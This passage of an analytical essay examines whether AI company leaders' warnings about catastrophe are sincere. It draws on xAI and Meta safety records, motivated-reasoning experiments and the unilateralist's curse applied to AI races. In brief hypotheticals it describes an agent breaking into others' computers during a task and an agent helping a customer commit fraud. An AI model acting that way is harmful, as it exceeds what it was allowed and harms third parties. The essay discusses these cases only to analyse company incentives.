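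That was a notable change, because Meta had built its reputation in AI by publishing the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that open release was safer than the alternatives. Anyone who has the weights can easily disable a model's safeguards, as AI Lab Watch notes, and the developer can't take back weights it has published. Zuckerberg thus became more cautious about an irreversible kind of release, and he did so without saying that he feared a catastrophe. He may also have had commercial reasons, since Meta was spending heavily on models that it would otherwise have been giving away.

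On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Zuckerberg replied that every laboratory could already move at whatever pace safety required. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had all said that the industry should slow down together. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to make it safer and more secure, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

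The delay counts in his favour, but only he has explained it, and Meta had not published a release date that outsiders could measure it against. A model can also be late because it isn't good enough, as Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was. Meta's precautions also didn't prevent every accident, since the company had reported a break-in during testing the month before.

Zuckerberg wrote that people will not use agents that fail to do what they ask, and that laboratories "face significant liability if their models cause harm", so even a leader who cares only about profit has reason to be careful. If he is right, the public need not worry much about what a chief executive privately thinks.

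Both incentives are real, but they are weakest for the most harmful outcomes. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $20 trillion of damage can pay for only a twentieth of it, so its shareholders have far too little reason to prevent such a disaster. Customers mostly punish faults that affect them. They may never learn that an agent broke into someone else's computers while doing its job, and a customer committing fraud would have no complaint about an agent that helped him do it.

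The threat of being sued also depends on law, because legislators and courts have made companies answerable for the harm they do. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg nevertheless agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had argued that AI safety was more an engineering matter than a legal one and needed little new regulation.

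Zuckerberg made one commitment that would limit Meta if outsiders could check it. He said the company would use the significant majority of its computing power to serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is the development that alarmed Amodei most. But Meta needs a great deal of computing power to serve its billions of users anyway, and the remainder may still exceed a smaller laboratory's total.

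METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta among twelve developers that have published a safety framework. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 was firmer than xAI's draft of the same month. Meta promised not to release a model that crossed its high-risk threshold, and to stop developing one that crossed its critical threshold, until it had reduced the risk. But the framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It left out loss of control, the danger Musk talks about most, which xAI's framework did include.

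Critics of Meta have mainly objected to its release of model weights that anyone can modify, but it has also had a scandal comparable to Grok's. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Like xAI, Meta corrected an obvious fault only after outsiders had found it. It said the passages were a mistake and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

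### Other explanations

xAI's record is enough to show that a strong stated belief in catastrophic risk does not guarantee strong safeguards. If Zuckerberg has described the Muse delay accurately, Meta's shows that a leader may hold back a model without professing that belief. Two companies cannot show whether worried leaders are more careful on average, because xAI and Meta differ in much besides what their leaders say.

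Age is one such difference. xAI was two years old when it released Grok 4, while Meta had been running large online services for two decades. But xAI's youth is only a partial excuse. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took about as long as xAI to publish a policy of this kind, but its policy, published in September 2023, was the first, and xAI had that policy and several others to copy.

Meta also has more lawyers and engineers than xAI, which had only a few safety staff in 2025, according to AI Lab Watch. Musk could have hired more people for this work, since xAI was raising billions of dollars and a safety report costs very little compared with training a model.

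Liability and customers may explain more of the difference between the companies than their chief executives' beliefs do. Meta has a large business that lawsuits could damage, and its advertisers dislike scandal. xAI was a newcomer that attracted users partly by making Grok less restrained than its competitors, so each safeguard removed some of Grok's appeal. Both companies also became more careful under outside pressure, xAI after California legislated and Ofcom intervened, and Meta after Reuters began asking questions. If pressures like these account for most of the difference, the companies would behave much the same even if Musk and Zuckerberg exchanged beliefs.

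## Whether the warnings are sincere and how interest can bend a sincere belief

A chief executive's stated belief in catastrophic risk can't make anyone safer if it is insincere, and many people think the heads of AI companies don't believe their own warnings. In September 2026 the US Vice President, JD Vance, told reporters he felt a little weird about so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* notes that he named no company and did not explain what he thought they would gain.

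Other critics have suggested motives for the warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, accuses executives of drawing attention away from data centres and AI weapons while they grow very rich. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly says in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction pushes aside present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people.

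The charge with the clearest commercial motive is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese and cheaper to run, trailed the best closed American models by only a little over four months. Rules that kept such models off the market would be worth a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic.

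The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all of these stories clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

### Experts outside the companies

Alexander relies partly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. People who answer such a survey may be more worried than those who ignore it. The wording also matters, since in the previous round the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across different versions of the question. But even 38% would be far too many to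 explain by a corporate plot.

He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, who both began warning about it in 2023. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which isn't quite right about Hinton, who worked at Google until that year. But Hinton resigned so that he could speak more freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

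This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear of AI. It is weaker evidence that any particular chief executive is sincere, because an executive could repeat other people's worries without believing them.

### Would the plot make sense?

The warnings look like bad marketing. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that they encourage politicians to call for pauses and obstruct data centres when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. Hindustan Times reported that AI shares fell after the warnings of September 2026. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" and mocked Amodei by name, so the warnings did not win the companies much favour with the government they were asking for rules.

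The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their own employees from discussing extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if the warnings were a publicity campaign. However, a company may want its chief executive to control the message. An executive who talks about a danger in general terms, and then about the company's precautions, is more useful to it than a researcher who says on a podcast that the company should stop.

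The warnings make more sense as an attempt to influence rules that the companies expected anyway. Analysts and former officials told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried, that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say over their own safety requirements before the midterm elections and their stock-market listings. A national poll that thezvi cites found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop, so warnings could win public favour. This plan would be sensible, and it doesn't require anyone to lie, because a chief executive who truly fears AI would also want a say in the rules for it.

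### What they said before they had companies

Amodei's record goes back further than Alexander reports. In May 2011 he joined a call between Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They discussed a small institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that studied how to make superhuman AI safe. Tallinn compared its work to defusing a bomb. According to Karnofsky and Tallinn's notes (2011), Amodei answered that "there may or may not be a bomb", and that trying to defuse it might set it off.

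In October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to please people by making them smile and, once it is powerful enough, covers the world with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He suspected that many systems capable of ending the world would break down first, because the faults that made them dangerous would also stop them from working. But he did not dismiss the subject. He urged MIRI to explain in plain English why people should care, and he expected researchers to respond.

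Alexander therefore overstates when he says that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. In 2011 and 2013 Amodei took the problem seriously enough to argue about it while working in another field, but he doubted the best-known account of it. By 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, he led safety research at OpenAI, then a non-profit, and said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety. His early doubts make him more believable, because someone who adopted a belief to sell a product probably would not have spent years questioning it first.

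Musk's warning also came early. Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype* opens with his line "we are summoning the demon", which he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, more than a year before OpenAI's launch and almost nine years before xAI's. He had invested in DeepMind but had no AI laboratory of his own to promote.

Altman published his essay on the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015. By June he was helping to set up OpenAI, and he said in public that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who collected these statements in late 2024, also quotes Altman as saying in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." A reader replied that Altman had behaved exactly like someone who stresses extinction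 to win support for OpenAI and then plays it down once that is more profitable. The journalist largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015, the year after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made the idea popular.

Hassabis fits Alexander's argument less well, because his best-known early warning came two years after he co-founded DeepMind. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson describes a 2012 meeting where Hassabis said that superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of humanity. Musk thought he might be right and put $5 million into DeepMind, partly to monitor it. So at least one warning helped an AI company raise money. The ethics board Hassabis asked for when he sold the company remains stronger evidence of his sincerity.

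### The chiefs who said nothing of the kind

If warnings of extinction helped to sell technology, more technology companies would have used them. The Obsolete Newsletter found that most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the idea of extinction or avoided it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, evidently without help from such warnings. In 2016 Zuckerberg called worries about an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Two years earlier, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, he had invited Musk to dinner to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

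The contrast between executives who warn of catastrophe and those who don't is less sharp than it was. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI, but in September 2026 he said that an AI outside human control would not be worth pursuing, Hindustan Times reports. The other executives' silence is also better evidence about whether the warnings are hype than about whether they are aimed at regulatory capture. Nvidia sells chips to everybody and gains when everybody builds quickly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of most competitors and could gain from rules that held others back.

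The warnings are probably sincere. Amodei and Musk were discussing the danger when they had little to gain from it, and an employee at one of the leading companies told the newsletter that, in private, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." Altman's sincerity is less certain because he founded his company soon after his essay and has often changed his tone.

Sincerity offers limited reassurance, though, because commercial interests can shape what people believe. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of these views are "very genuinely held", but he still thinks commercial interests play a large part. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* goes further, suggesting that the industry has come to believe its own myth. A chief executive who lies about the danger at least knows what he really thinks of a worrying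 test result, whereas one who has talked himself into approving a model has nothing to hide and sees no reason to look at the result again.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and they believe it only if they can find enough support. Their wish influences which memories come to mind, which studies they check for flaws and when they stop looking. Each step feels like ordinary reasoning, so they keep what she called an "illusion of objectivity".

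In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the danger as minor. This looks like wishful thinking, but the women may instead have been relying on experience, since drinking coffee for years without falling ill is a little evidence that it is safe.

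Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein avoided this difficulty by assigning interests at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments in which pairs of students read the same documents from a real lawsuit. A motorcyclist was seeking $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and named a fair settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a bonus, so the students had a reason to be accurate.

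On average, students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher than those playing the driver, and the settlements they considered fair were about $17,700 higher. In a later version, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. For them, the gap between the two sides' guesses was about $6,900, and 6% of negotiations failed. Among students who knew their side from the start, the gap was about $18,500, and 28% of negotiations failed. Most of the bias had apparently entered while the students were reading. A chief executive is in a similar position to the students who knew their side from the start, because he already wants to release the model when he reads its safety reports.

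Interest can also bend the judgment of professionals. Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague asked presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. Salaries in the districts the unions listed were on average about 2.4% higher than in those the boards listed, a gap of roughly half a typical annual raise. AI companies make a similar choice when they pick which competitors to judge their own precautions against.

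When the researchers explained the bias before the negotiation, students expected their opponents to be biased but didn't correct their own guesses. This makes Amodei's and Altman's remarks about what power does to people less reassuring, because a leader can describe the temptation accurately and still assume that it mainly affects his rivals.

Asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and failed negotiations fell from 35% to 4%. An AI company could easily copy this by requiring its chief executive to write down the best argument against a release before approving it.

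### How it works in someone who fears AI

A leader's sincere fear of AI gives him a motive to find danger, but it can also strengthen this bias by giving him a second motive, besides money, to overlook risks. If he believes that his company is more careful than its rivals, he also wants its models to be safe for the sake of his mission. He may find this motive harder to notice and resist than the wish to make money, because wanting to save the world does not feel like a bias.

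A chief executive can approve any number of models and still fear AI in general, because no test result can contradict an argument about future systems. Deciding whether to approve a particular model raises narrower questions, such as whether an odd result was a fault in the test, whether a safeguard would have caught it, and whether another company's model did the same. Each has a reassuring answer that might be true. According to Kunda, people can bend their conclusions only as far as the evidence allows, so the executive has the most room to reassure himself when the evidence is ambiguous.

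The decision to repeat a test is especially easy for interest to bend. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people took longer to accept an unwelcome result from a supposed medical test than a welcome one, and more often repeated the test after an unwelcome result. Suppose a safety test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time, and a company accepts every clean result but repeats the test once after a bad one. If the two results are independent, the chance of clearing a dangerous model rises from 30% to 51%. This can happen without anyone lying or ignoring a result, and staff may have a sensible reason for each repeat.

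Adding up a leader's risk estimates for individual models can show that they conflict with what he says about AI in general. In an invented example, the heads of four companies each put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 20%. Each company releases five major models a year, or 200 among them over the decade, and each leader approves each of his own because he puts its chance of causing a catastrophe at one in 100,000. Those estimates add up to a risk of about 0.2%, a hundredth of what the leaders say they fear. One leader could explain the difference by blaming the other three, but all four can't be right about that. They could also believe that the danger lies in training, in internal use or in models that don't exist yet. In that case, each should be able to describe the result that would make him stop.

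### Admitting the conflict of interest

Both Altman and Amodei have said that people like them should not hold so much power unchecked. An experiment on conflicts of interest gives some reason not to trust someone more for admitting this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. These estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate answers. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, gave each estimator a suggested figure.

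Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator did not know how they were paid, and about $24 if the estimator knew. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration. They did worse than estimators who did not know, while their advisers did better. The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

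This doesn't show that Altman or Amodei behaves worse because he has spoken frankly. The advisers were strangers in a laboratory with no reputation to protect, whereas a chief executive makes decisions for years in front of journalists and former colleagues. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein also found in 2014 that disclosure can improve advice when advisers can avoid the conflict, because many then avoid it so that they have nothing to disclose. A chief executive could avoid part of his conflict by letting somebody with no stake in the company decide on releases.

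The estimators' mistake is more relevant than the advisers'. A listener who knows that a speaker has a conflict of interest still doesn't know how far to discount what the speaker says. The estimators could at least ignore their advisers and write down their own number, but the public has no such choice when a company releases a model.

### Does doing good excuse doing harm?

A leader who has warned the world, signed the statement on extinction and paid for safety research may feel that he has earned the right to take a risk. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In a study by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), participants wrote a short story about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, and then could give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $5.30 for those who used unflattering ones.

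The finding has not held up well. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three failed attempts to reproduce results from that study, the last with 940 people. The next year they combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a small to moderate effect on average, but published studies showed a larger effect than unpublished ones, as one would expect if journals preferred positive results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for such a preference in 2019, one method left a small effect and another left none.

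It would therefore be wrong to claim that warning about AI makes leaders reckless, though moral licensing might occur in some of them. The lawsuit experiments give a much stronger reason to distrust leaders' judgement, because the researchers assigned the participants' interests and the bias was large.

### Everyone has motives

Defenders of the AI leaders can fairly reply that their critics have motives too, and that dismissing everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone to listen to. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. David Sacks, who blames the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist. Big Technology points out that people who resign in protest can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, although it doesn't think this invalidates their warnings.

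Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics, argues that theories about corporate motives have overshadowed careful study of the risk itself. They are right when the question is whether AI is dangerous, because an argument is as good as its evidence, whoever makes it. But people who cannot see a company's test results have to rely on the judgement of someone who can, and that person's interests then matter a great deal. The biases of critics such as LeCun and Sacks do less damage, because neither man can release OpenAI's next model.

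### Telling bias from a change of mind

We can't tell from motives alone whether a change of view was honest. The Obsolete Newsletter observed in 2024 that Altman and Amodei had sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. It blamed pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators but allowed that their opinions might have changed with the evidence. Altman could have pointed out in 2023 that chatbots had turned out to be fairly obedient, which is a real reason for some optimism, though perhaps not about systems much cleverer than people. The theory that the warnings were hype to attract investment doesn't explain the softer tone very well, since the companies were raising enormous sums at the time.

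One useful sign is whether the leader said beforehand what would change his mind. Amodei did so when he made his support for stronger rules depend on evidence of "concrete danger", but that phrase leaves a lot of room to decide when the danger has arrived. A specific test result, agreed with outsiders before anyone runs the test, would leave much less room.

The direction of many changes can also suggest whether interest is bending a belief. If honest revisions were as likely to be inconvenient as convenient, five convenient ones in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was convenient, and so was Altman's opposition to prior government approval in 2025. But evidence can also point the same way for years, so a run of convenient changes should prompt questions about the reasons for each.

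Those reasons should also apply when they work against the company. A company that relaxes a rule because its tests have become unreliable should also distrust the tests that its models passed, and repeat some of those as well. Outsiders could check this if companies published how often they ran each test and what prompted each repeat. METR's staff at Anthropic could go further by recording their own verdict on a model before they learn the chief executive's decision. If their disagreements with him went in each direction about equally often, his errors would look like ordinary ones. If he were nearly always the one who judged the model safe enough, the pattern would be hard to attribute to chance.

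## Why those in charge tend to believe they should build the technology

People who fear AI and decide against building it do not become heads of AI companies. A chief executive who fears AI therefore differs from many others who share that fear even before his first decision in the job, because he already thought he should build it. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who ends up in a position, not from what the position does to them. Motivated reasoning can also distort his judgement once he runs the company, but the people in charge would tend to favour building even if money and power influenced no one's thinking.

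OpenAI's early safety team is a small example. In July 2017 it consisted of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, according to an interview with Amodei that Alexander quotes. Both later left. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano started an AI alignment non-profit in 2021. Christiano later put the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at 50/50, and Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These estimates are for different outcomes, so the gap between them means little. The two men had the same job and similar worries, but only Amodei, who chose to build frontier models, now has a say over whether to release one.

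According to the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and those who did had found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. This argument is partly circular, because it counts founding such a company as a sign that the founder didn't understand. Selection also affects the critics, since if anyone overrates the danger, it is likely to be the people who campaign against superhuman AI. But a founder can act on a mistaken belief without first having to persuade anyone, as a campaigner would.

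### Those who left and those who stayed

Alexander reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 50%, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares when he left, put it at about 80%. Musk's estimate of 10% to 20% falls within Hinton's range, so people who build AI can't be neatly distinguished from those who don't by how likely they think catastrophe is.

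Jacob Coxon, who had come from OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that his shares would have started to vest two months later. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon still had a financial stake in the industry because he kept his OpenAI shares, but he could have made more money by waiting two months to give the same warning.

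Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he objected to its reason for building AI at all. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said people at Anthropic understood the risks well but felt compelled to race because they believed someone less careful would otherwise build the technology first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should be deciding on in a company's internal chat. He also thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and made it easier to justify pushing ahead.

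Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) inferred that Hubinger accepts an argument Coxon rejected, that stopping would leave AI development to those who worry least about the risk.

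A safety researcher has a better reason to stay at an AI company than a founder has to start one. Hubinger's work is meant to reduce the danger, and if he resigned, Anthropic would presumably carry on and replace him with someone who might be less able or less worried. But his presence also helps Anthropic recruit people and look responsible, which he would have to count as a reason to leave.

When worried employees leave, the people who remain to advise the chief executive are less worried on average. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, recalls in *Principles for the AGI Race* that an early draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not specify whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level of risk. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such a model, and OpenAI made one. By the time he wrote about it,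 he and many or all of the others who had spoken up had resigned. If the board later promotes someone from inside the company, it will choose among those who stayed.

### A chain of foundings

DeepMind's founders had no leading AGI company to distrust when they started in 2010. They knew of the danger, and one of them, Shane Legg, later put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." OpenAI's founders were thinking about DeepMind and its owner from the beginning.

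On 25 May 2015, three months after his essay on the greatest threat to humanity, Altman emailed Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. The email appears in *OpenAI email archives*, an online compilation of messages from Musk's lawsuit.

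According to Roytburg, Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI's story began when Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. In a 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever and Brockman resisted Musk's own bid for control but shared his concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". One reader of the compilation found this fear strange because Hassabis's values seem ordinary and humane.

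Anthropic's founders in turn distrusted OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win. According to Alexander, disputes like this turned Amodei against Brockman. But in January 2018 Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Amodei had at least tried cooperation before he left to found Anthropic, but Anthropic became another competitor in the race he had wanted to prevent.

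In 2023 Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped create as a safeguard against Google and would soon sue. Each new company after DeepMind thus had founders who feared the technology and did not trust the existing builders with it. Many other people presumably held the same two beliefs but did not start a company.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, the person who takes it tends to be the one who most overrates it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in 1859, but only one needed to think it a good idea. The landowner Thomas Austin did, and the rabbits he released destroyed large areas of farmland.

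Suppose building some AI system has a true net value of −1 for the world, but nobody knows this. Each potential founder estimates the value with a random error, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. He builds if his estimate is above zero, so he wrongly builds if his error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If *p* is that probability and *N* is the number of potential founders, the chance that at least one builds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is about 58% with five founders and about 82% with ten.

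In this example, all ten founders want what is best for the world and none is biased, so their estimates of the project's value are correct on average. But the most optimistic founder will typically think it is worth about +0.5. If self-interest also raised everyone's estimate by half a point, the chance that at least one founder in a group of five would build it would rise from 58% to 84%.

The errors in the example are independent, but real founders read the same books and talk to each other. To the extent that they make the same mistakes, ten founders behave more like two or three, and the curse is weaker. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many founders there were.

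The error concerns the net value of building, so a founder can think AI is very dangerous and still be optimistic about building it. One founder might put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if he stays out and 25% if he builds, because he trusts his own precautions. Another might put it at 10% if he stays out and 12% if he builds, because a new competitor would make everyone hurry. If they care only about reducing the risk, the first builds and the second does not, although the first is far more frightened. A chief executive who warns the public about AI reveals how dangerous he thinks it is, but if a mistake put him in charge, it may have been overestimating how much his own involvement reduces the danger.

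Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including one borrowed from auctions. The winner of an auction has often overrated what he bought, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a potential founder could build only if he thinks the project is worth much more than zero. If projects are as likely to be good as bad, each of four potential founders should go ahead only if he estimates the project's value at about 1 or more. For a project truly worth −1, this cuts the chance that any of them starts it from 50% to 9%. A project truly worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. Saunders recommends something similar for risky decisions about AI. He thinks that benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides do not justify a serious risk to others, but that benefits ten times as large might, if the person deciding is confident that his estimate isn't off by a factor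 of ten.

Another remedy is a majority vote among everyone able to act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this leaves out people who could have acquired the means to act but didn't because they judged the project to be bad. The same problem would arise if AI companies agreed among themselves how fast to develop the technology, because everyone voting would already have decided to build it, and Christiano and Coxon would have no vote.

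The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, so well-meaning companies can start a dangerous race more easily than they can end it. If a pause is truly worth +1 and ten developers judge it with the same spread of errors as before, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 82%. Hassabis said a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed. That condition would give a veto to whichever developer most underrated the pause.

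Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support holding back, because mavericks who ignored their contemporaries often brought about what people now regard as progress. A critic emphasises this concession in the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical record is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, since nobody would have survived to record it.

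### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

The example with a value of −1 assumes that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out. Founders of AI companies can reply that a careful company will do less harm than a careless one, so the careful one should build first. This is their best answer to the curse, but it holds only if others will build the technology anyway, the new company will be safer than those others, and its entry will not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

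The answer can fail even if the founder is nearly certain about his rivals. Take again the leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if his company builds and 22% if it leaves the field to others. If there is only a 90% chance that the others would build, staying out leaves a risk of 19.8%, and the advantage of building has disappeared. (A founder would also weigh the good that AI could do, which this sum leaves out.)

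In 2015 Altman had good reason to expect that others would build AI, since Google was already paying for DeepMind's research, but they were less certain to succeed soon. He thought OpenAI could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. If so few people mattered, their choice of projects might have changed the pace of the whole field. Musk wrote in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This may be sound business advice, but a founder who follows it will always conclude that he has to race.

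The same doubt applies to competition with China. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* objects that OpenAI's founders did not cite China as a reason when they began. That seems right about 2015, but by July 2017 Musk had sent Sutskever and Brockman an article about China's plans for AI and suggested that those plans might be a reason to change course.

By 2026 the first premise, that others would build the technology anyway, was much stronger. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers would carry on. But earlier founders helped make the premise true by starting AI companies because they believed it.

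OpenAI's founders had some reason to think they would be safer than Google. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk and Amodei both helped build OpenAI but came to distrust it. Either they were wrong, and founders are poor judges of their competitors, or they were right, and a company can start out as the safer choice but not remain so. Anthropic's record supports the second premise best, and xAI's supports it least.

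The emails are particularly damaging to the third premise. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to its recruits. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. Higher salaries may only move researchers from one company to another, but in July 2017 Sutskever wanted more than eight times as many graphics processors as soon as possible, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage" after that. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google merged its AI teams to release products faster. Amodei grants that being ahead accelerates the field, though he thinks Anthropic's good example can make up for it. The premise becomes more plausible as more companies compete,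 because a sixth competitor probably changes the pace less than the second did.

The founders' answer overcomes the curse when the technology will arrive whatever any one of them decides. Each founder then only has to judge whether his own entry improves matters, and he may be right to enter even if the world would be better off without the technology. But he can also misjudge the effect of his entry, and the founders who overrate it most are the most likely to enter. If entry is truly worth −1 and they judge it with the same errors as before, on average 1.6 of every ten potential founders will enter by mistake. Each of them may add to the harm, whereas in the original example only the first builder mattered. So the founders' answer is convincing only when the evidence that a company is safer doesn't depend on its founder's own judgment of himself.

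Even a good answer can be a reason for a company to stay in the field without being a reason to go faster, especially if the company is already well ahead. Saunders thinks that anyone who races should write down in advance what would make them stop, keep checking how close their rivals really are, and seriously try to negotiate. He suggests that an AI company that stops racing could work on making its existing models more reliable, and does not expect it to stop work altogether.

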